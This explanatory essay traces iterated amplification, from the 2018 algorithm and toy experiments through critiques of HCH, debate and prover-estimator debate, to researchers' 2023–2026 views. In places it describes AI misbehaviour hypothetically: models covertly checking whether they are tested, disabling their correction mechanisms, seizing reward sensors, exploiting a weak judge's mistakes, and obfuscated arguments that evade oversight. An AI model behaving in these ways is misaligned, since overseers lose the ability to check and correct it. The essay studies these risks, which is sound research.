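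Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the proposal into a complete algorithm at the company OpenAI. They wanted a way to train systems on tasks such as designing a transit system, which nobody can demonstrate or judge well enough to provide a training signal. Their algorithm has a human H, a model X that learns to answer questions, and a second model H′ that learns to imitate the human's part. Four processes run in parallel:

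1. Draw a question Q from a chosen distribution of questions, D. H asks a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and X answers each of them. H then writes an answer to Q. Record every step.
2. Train H′ on these records to predict which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. Draw more questions from D and answer them in the same way, with H′ in place of H. Save each question with its answer.
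4. Train X to give the saved answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns those answers too. The collaboration can be inefficient. If ten copies of X with a human coordinator do 10% better than one copy, X can still improve by learning from them.

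If each stage of training worked perfectly, X would answer as H does alone after the first stage, as H does with ten helpers after the second, and as Slepnev's tree does after the tenth. No training example would take more than one person-day and ten calls to X. A real model won't copy its training data perfectly, and it doesn't have to work through the tree internally. Christiano and colleagues expected X to find its own shortcuts, since solving the parts of a problem separately is often less efficient than considering it as a whole.

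H′ is a practical addition that reduces the human's work. It only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. Christiano had similarly proposed in 2014 that an assistant could learn a user's individual steps instead of their finished answers.

### The 2018 experiments

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as in "its very early stages". The method relies on the assumptions that people can divide a piece of a task into smaller parts and that they can do the smallest parts themselves. For example, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two, and could eventually check whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The experiments didn't test either assumption, because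 a short script replaced the human.

Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems whose right answers they could compute. X was a small Transformer, the kind of neural network now standard in language models.

| Task | Example of a question | How the script splits it | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Do half the repeats, then the other half, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
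| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones? | Look up the definition, then ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
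| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 13 repeats, for instance, the script queries its position after six repeats, queries where an item starting there would be after six more, and looks up the last move. It can look up single moves directly, and the result is always correct. The problems started at size 8 and grew to size 64 as X's accuracy improved.

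The team compared this with ordinary supervised training, in which the same kind of model learns from correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, although the only correct answers X saw were those produced by the script and its subquestions. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised training used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification called the script between 6,000 and 24,000 times. This difference would matter a great deal if H were an expert paid by the hour. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more data, but thought that learning to split questions would generally still take less data than learning the whole behavior.

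X was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and errors on easy questions carried over to harder ones. If X is right 99% of the time on each half of a problem and the errors are independent, the combined answer is right only about 98% of the time. In these tasks X kept improving on the easy questions, so the loss in accuracy stayed small.

Shortest path is the most interesting case because its questions are circular. To find the first step from x to y, the script asks X that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbor of x, and keeps whichever is closer to y. This is a form of the search that Christiano had called dangerous in 2014 because an answer might win by being persuasive, a risk that doesn't arise when the answers are vertices in a graph. The search worked here because a random pick sometimes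 finds the best step, the comparison selects it, and X learns to return it.

The experiments differ most from the 2014 program in how the training questions were chosen. The repaired version of that program generated its own training questions, modeled on the ones people asked J. In 2018 the team chose the distribution D by hand, so that any subquestion of a likely question would also be reasonably likely. For the shuffle task, picking the number of repeats, k, uniformly from 2 to 63 would have given over half the questions 32 or more repeats. The team instead picked one of five ranges at random (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) and then a number within it. Halving a number from any range but the lowest gives a number in the range below, so X trained equally often on each range.

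The experiments therefore did not test the 2014 repair. Christiano and colleagues listed the hand-picked questions among their simplifications and wrote that in a realistic setting, the designer would be responsible for constructing D. Constructing D looks harder for open-ended questions than it was in the experiments, because nobody can list in advance all the subquestions people will want to ask. The 2014 method would at least have collected these subquestions automatically.

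### What Christiano wanted from it by 2018

Christiano corrected serious errors in earlier drafts of Zhu's FAQ and endorsed the final version as a reasonable account of his views. The FAQ describes the goal as AI assistants that can be arbitrarily powerful, are competitive with unaligned alternatives, and only try to help their operators, which in particular means never trying to kill or manipulate them. The assistants have to be competitive because Zhu, in describing the agenda, assumes a race in which people who care less about safety are also building AI.

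This goal is more modest than the one in 2014, when the machine was supposed to act on the right answer to "What should the machine do?" The FAQ explicitly excludes solving the problem of specifying human values, making centuries of philosophical progress and preventing nuclear war. An assistant might help with all of these, much as a team of 1,000 competent people could in ten years, but the operators would still be in charge. Christiano had wanted to build a long reflection into the machine's goal, but under this approach people can do that reflection later, with the assistant's help.

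Zhu also explains that repeatedly copying an amplified system mainly gets each new model started, though it is often mistaken for the whole method. Most of the assurance that the new model is safe is supposed to come from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified system rewards the model for good behavior, occasionally examines its reasoning in great detail, and punishes any sign of subversion. The new model should be stronger than the old one but much weaker than many copies of the old one working together, so that those copies can check its reasoning.

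Good intentions might still become distorted through a hundred successive delegations between assistants. Christiano's answer was to aim for corrigibility, which Zhu describes as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible assistant asks its overseer when it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. Christiano's intuition was that corrigibility is simple enough to learn and tends to reinforce itself, because a somewhat corrigible agent will try to become more so. He agreed that this might be wrong and said that if so, he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

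Zhu described the agenda as "not very close" to complete. Its open problems included guaranteeing good behavior in the worst case, understanding what goes on inside a neural network, defining corrigibility formally, and amplifying a system without making it misaligned. Christiano was still hopeful. In 2017, in a passage that a reader later quoted under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he saw "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents to be benign. In August 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance. He expected some of iterated amplification's subproblems to matter even if the solution turned out to be a different approach.

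## Does the approach work? The premises, the evidence and the later verdicts

In the 2018 experiments, a short script split every question correctly. With real people and open-ended questions, the approach depends on several conditions that were assumed in the experiments. People must be able to break hard questions into easier ones, and the combined answers must amount to something like the person's own reflection. Each new model must preserve the alignment of the system that trained it, and someone must be able to find the mistakes.

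### Splitting hard questions

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the first of these assumptions, drawing on the organizations he had worked in and around. Companies and governments already divide large problems among many people, and they often do it badly. He attributed this to a scarcity of clean ways to divide a problem, and argued that anyone who could find them reliably and at scale would make a lot of money. Some bureaucracies have almost the same purpose as HCH. An intelligence agency, for example, exists to help the person at the top decide. As far as Wentworth could tell, these bureaucracies were no less dysfunctional than the rest.

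He also argued that recognizing good work in a subject takes some knowledge of it. A manager who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fake can hire someone to do it, but then has to judge that person too. Adding more staff or more copies of the manager won't solve this.

Wei Dai was also skeptical of HCH but thought Wentworth relied too much on the comparison with human institutions. Copies of one person all want the same thing, and in theory their labor is free and unlimited. Economists explain large firms and market inefficiencies mostly by people's differing interests, and Dai pointed out that these explanations don't apply if everyone's interests are the same. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where almost everyone worked toward the same goal, and coordination was still hard.

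Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules for what each of them could do. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone brought home. They trusted each other to report honestly, but they still needed the price to know how much their plans would burden the others. Dai didn't dispute this, but he thought HCH might work out such burdens easily because it has endless free labor.

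One defender of HCH argued that it could spend over 99% of its effort on avoiding mistakes. The person at the top could pass the question unchanged to a scientific community in which many teams try different approaches and criticize each other's work. Wentworth objected that every defense of this kind adds another thing the person must know to do. He argued that if a team of excellent people can't list these things beforehand, access to HCH won't help, because they can't tell whether it is asking the right questions unless they already know what those questions are. The defender replied that the system includes a human because nobody can write the full list.

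The defender conceded that iterated amplification can't support such elaborate arrangements, so the comparison with bureaucracies applies better to it than to HCH. In the 2018 algorithm, the human asks a fixed number of subquestions and then has to answer. This concession seems important. Wentworth's evidence from offices doesn't settle what an unlimited tree of careful copies could do, but nobody is going to build such a tree.

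### Whether the parts add up to reflection

Even if the splitting works, a tree of people who each think briefly might not produce the answer a person would reach on reflection, which is what the 2014 post promised. In a 2021 discussion, a skeptic asked where anyone had got the idea that HCH gives the same benefits as one person thinking for a long time.

Ajeya Cotra, who had written a summary of iterated amplification, explained the intuition with the example of buying a house. Someone with plenty of time could visit every neighborhood in hundreds of cities and check each for features such as safety, price and walkability. Someone with an army of clones could send one to check each feature of each neighborhood. Other clones would combine the reports into a judgment of each neighborhood, and still others would compare neighborhoods in pairs until one was left. The skeptic said that this just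 assumes problems can be split into parts. Cotra agreed, but said that for alignment, the question that has to be split is how good an AI's proposed action is.

Christiano said that the comparison was what he had in mind "if all goes well", and that nobody knew whether it would. He also said that it isn't clear what it would mean for a human to think for 10,000 years, and that letting someone live that long wouldn't guarantee good values either. Another participant thought the comparison didn't need to be literally true, because the safety argument only requires a large team of copies of a non-expert to be as capable as an expert. The skeptic found this more sensible.

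It is also a weaker claim than Christiano's original one, because even if a team matches an expert's ability, we do not know whether its members would endorse its conclusions.

Wentworth gave a reason to think they might not be. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores their subquestion and instead writes a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the readers above find it persuasive, they pass it on. In a very large tree there are many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those people are most inclined to repeat, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if everyone in the tree means well. It is a milder version of the virus in the 2014 post, and it doesn't require a text that works on every reader. One participant suggested giving each person a laboratory, so that they could check many of the answers by experiment.

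Dai's doubts were strongest about philosophy, where experiments can't settle disagreements. He had argued that without experiments or proofs as a check, human thinking tends to diverge, as political and religious beliefs do. He raised this again in July 2023, commenting on *linkpost introducing superalignment*, a LessWrong post about a new research program at OpenAI. One of his examples was Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. Most professional decision theorists apparently favor taking both boxes, which Dai considers a mistake. He also said that almost everyone is overconfident about morality. He asked Christiano how future historians would explain that HCH had been a good target for AI despite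 all this, and whether AI companies ought to have much stronger theoretical foundations before relying on such plans.

Christiano's best defense is probably the more modest goal he had adopted by 2018, under which assistants only have to help and people can do the philosophy later. HCH then has much less to do. But an overseer who evaluates an assistant's advice on a moral question still has to reason about morality.

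### Whether training preserves good intent

Even if the tree were perfect, the system would only be a copy of it, and copying could introduce motives that the original didn't have. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see how preserving alignment while increasing capability was "supposed to work at all."

He expanded on this in the discussion of Zhu's FAQ. A model can match all its training examples and still behave strangely on inputs that look ordinary, as image classifiers do when someone alters a picture slightly to fool them. Yudkowsky expected the same of a model trained on examples of good behavior. He also doubted that training powerful enough to reproduce humanlike thinking would add no goals of its own. He granted that corrigibility might be simpler than human values as a whole, but he thought it would be very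 hard to learn from labeled data because deferring to others conflicts with almost every way a mind can work.

Christiano replied that ordinary errors on unfamiliar inputs are manageable because one can retrain the model on those inputs, as often as needed. The harder case is a model that rarely fails but, when it does, dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it. For that case, he wanted training methods that would rule out the worst failures altogether. He hoped to arrange oversight so that if a model had learned how to cause a catastrophe, it would not be much harder for the model to explain how, but he admitted this was complicated.

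They also disagreed about what such oversight would prove. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who can inspect each step of an AI's thinking, and be sure that together the steps are intelligent and safe, has already solved alignment and can build the AI directly. Christiano answered that a person could know which steps are safe without knowing which are effective, so an AI built directly might be hopelessly slow. He said he felt the work was making continuous, significant progress.

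Another commenter found a gap in the argument that good behavior carries over from one round to the next. The argument assumed that the amplified system performs well on average and never works against its overseer. But the amplified system also has to check the faster model that training produces for bad motives, and a system that meets both conditions can still miss a rare and obscure one. The argument therefore needs a third guarantee, that each system can detect such problems in its successor and can also detect any loss of that ability.

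A reader made the worry more concrete by imagining a model that spends 99% of its thinking on being helpful and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether anyone is testing it.

Christiano's later writing partly supports the critics. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), he warns that training against bad behavior could produce models that still seek reward and "simply try harder to avoid being penalized." He thinks evidence from recent years has made this look more likely. The amplified overseer he was counting on in 2018 might still succeed where ordinary penalties fail, but only if it can find what the model is hiding.

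### Finding the error in an argument

The clearest evidence about this comes from debate, a method closely related to amplification, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Amplification works through all the parts of a problem, but a debate follows only the disputed part, narrowing it until the judge can check it.

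*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One system writes the code, and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the calculation, the second disputes one library call, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

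The debate works because the critic can say where the flaw is. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described debates with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

A toy case from arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let N be a 2,000-digit product of two secret 1,000-digit primes. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It divides the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims, separately for each range, that it contains no divisor of N. The opponent can use a quick test to find that N is not prime, so it knows that one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and the rules require the opponent to choose one claim to attack. If it guesses, it has about a one in ten chance of choosing correctly, and then the debater splits that range into ten more. The opponent needs about a thousand correct guesses in a row to reach the divisor.

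Amplification has a similar weakness, because an overseer who checks the claims one at a time would find each plausible. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also arose naturally in the work Barnes reported.

An earlier remedy required the debater to write out its whole argument in a form a human could judge. In the software example, the coder would have to document every part of the program well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance, which would lose most of the time that debate saves. In prover-estimator debate, the prover still breaks its claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

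In the toy case, the estimator could give each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. At those probabilities, we should expect about one claim to be false, so they don't support the conclusion that N is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, and it can't find the divisor either. The side that made the argument now has to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

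This protection has a drawback, because a sound argument can also fail if the estimator assigns slightly too low a probability to many of its parts. If a conclusion depends on a hundred independent claims and the estimator gives each a 99% chance, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in these probabilities. The prover needs only one stable argument, but it may be unable to find one for some true claims, and the protocol then rejects them. The chess strategy in the 2014 post seems fragile in this way, since a win for white depends on having an answer to every reply black can make.

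Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability. The result still concerns idealized players. It gives researchers a protocol to try and a condition to look for, but doesn't show how often real arguments about science or policy are stable.

Other recent work on debate is encouraging about how much a judge has to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge need only check a number of parts of the debate that grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the computation in dispute. Making the computation a million (about 2²⁰) times larger therefore adds only some fixed multiple of 20 checks. The proof doesn't show how hard it is for the debaters to find a flaw.

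Experiments have given mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can help when one side can show the judge a passage of text that the judge hasn't seen. Earlier studies of weak judges and strong debaters in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. The paper itself tests a narrower requirement, that debate give a weak judge a more accurate signal about answers that can be verified. According to its title, debate meets that requirement.

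*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI judges do so. This matters because training at scale would need AI judges for most of the work. The paper also describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge made them more accurate in mathematics, but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. Christiano had left a version of this problem open in *Automated assistants*.

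### What Christiano and Leike thought in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a program led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that aimed to build a roughly human-level AI researcher within four years and have it work on aligning more powerful systems. Dai asked on LessWrong whether the problem of obfuscated arguments had made people lose interest in amplification and debate. Leike and Christiano answered, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*.

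Christiano thought neither method was likely to "scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress", which he was working on himself. He considered obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle, but he saw little sign that they were yet a practical problem for systems modestly smarter than people. He said most research on splitting tasks had run into more boring difficulties.

He hadn't given up on splitting tasks, either. He described it as a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the labs, and said it was becoming more important. His main regret was that working on it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been premature. He no longer expected the method to go nearly as far as he had hoped in 2017, but he still thought that how well people could turn computing power into intelligence without losing alignment was one of the major factors in whether AI kills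 us.

Leike agreed about the limit but was less troubled by it. He said there had never been good reason to believe that these methods would scale indefinitely, and he didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many minds. He only needed the methods to work well enough to train an AI that could do alignment research, and he expected other techniques, such as interpretability and adversarial testing, to help. He thought people had published little because language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

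Christiano and Leike's real disagreement was about what to reward. Leike's method, recursive reward modeling, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems. Christiano understood him to see a larger role for letting systems act and judging the results. Christiano preferred to evaluate proposed actions before anyone carries them out. He acknowledged that this can make a system less competitive, since an AI may have information about the consequences that its overseer lacks. Rewarding results avoids that loss, but the highest reward may go to a system that takes control of the sensors or of the reward itself. In 2023 he considered neither problem large yet, and he expected a realistic system to mix the two approaches.

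Mowshowitz was more pessimistic than either of them. He compared a chain of systems, each aligning the next, to a game of telephone in which errors accumulate. Leike had argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Mowshowitz replied that the exceptions matter most, because a deceptive system would do its damage in the cases that are hard to evaluate. This is a good objection to relying on an average success rate, but it doesn't show how common such cases are below the level Leike was aiming for.

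### The position in 2026

By August 2026 Christiano had returned as executive director to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he had founded. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He used "break down" to mean that nobody could use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He added that methods that are sound in principle could still fail because developers apply them badly.

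He expects methods that prevent malicious behavior to reach their limit when people, advised by AI systems they can't trust, fail to recognize such behavior even after someone points it out. At that point, an overseer can't tell whether an assistant is reporting a real threat or raising a false alarm. Amplification and debate depend on the overseer being able to tell the difference.

A reader objected that talk of existing methods gave the labs too much credit. The reader thought that most of what the labs called alignment was ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and that nothing they had deployed had a chance of scaling much further. Christiano said that he counted such adjustments among existing methods and thought they were more likely to help than the reader did. Neither said the labs were relying on amplification or debate.

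Christiano describes ARC's research as a backup plan. ARC wants to explain mathematically how a network produces its behavior, use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and train against any bad behavior predicted, rather than have people judge the network's answers. He gives this about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's human researchers obsolete. Looking back, he was mostly proud of an essay on alignment he wrote in 2016 but thought he had put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding.

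The backup plan still needs a goal. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (from between November 2025 and June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer lists "something to align to" as one of the plan's ingredients. He means a mathematically well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. He writes that the best current proposals combine corrigibility with indirect normativity, which he describes as deferring to the model's guess about an idealized future self.

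Winer prefers a version that is less like science fiction than a committee of the thousand greatest minds. The AI would keep its user safe, help them learn about the world, and leave the hard questions to the person they later become. It would also have to improve the world by that person's eventual judgment without manipulating that judgment. Winer regards this as an unsolved technical problem. He calls it the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects it will be years before anyone there can test a solution.
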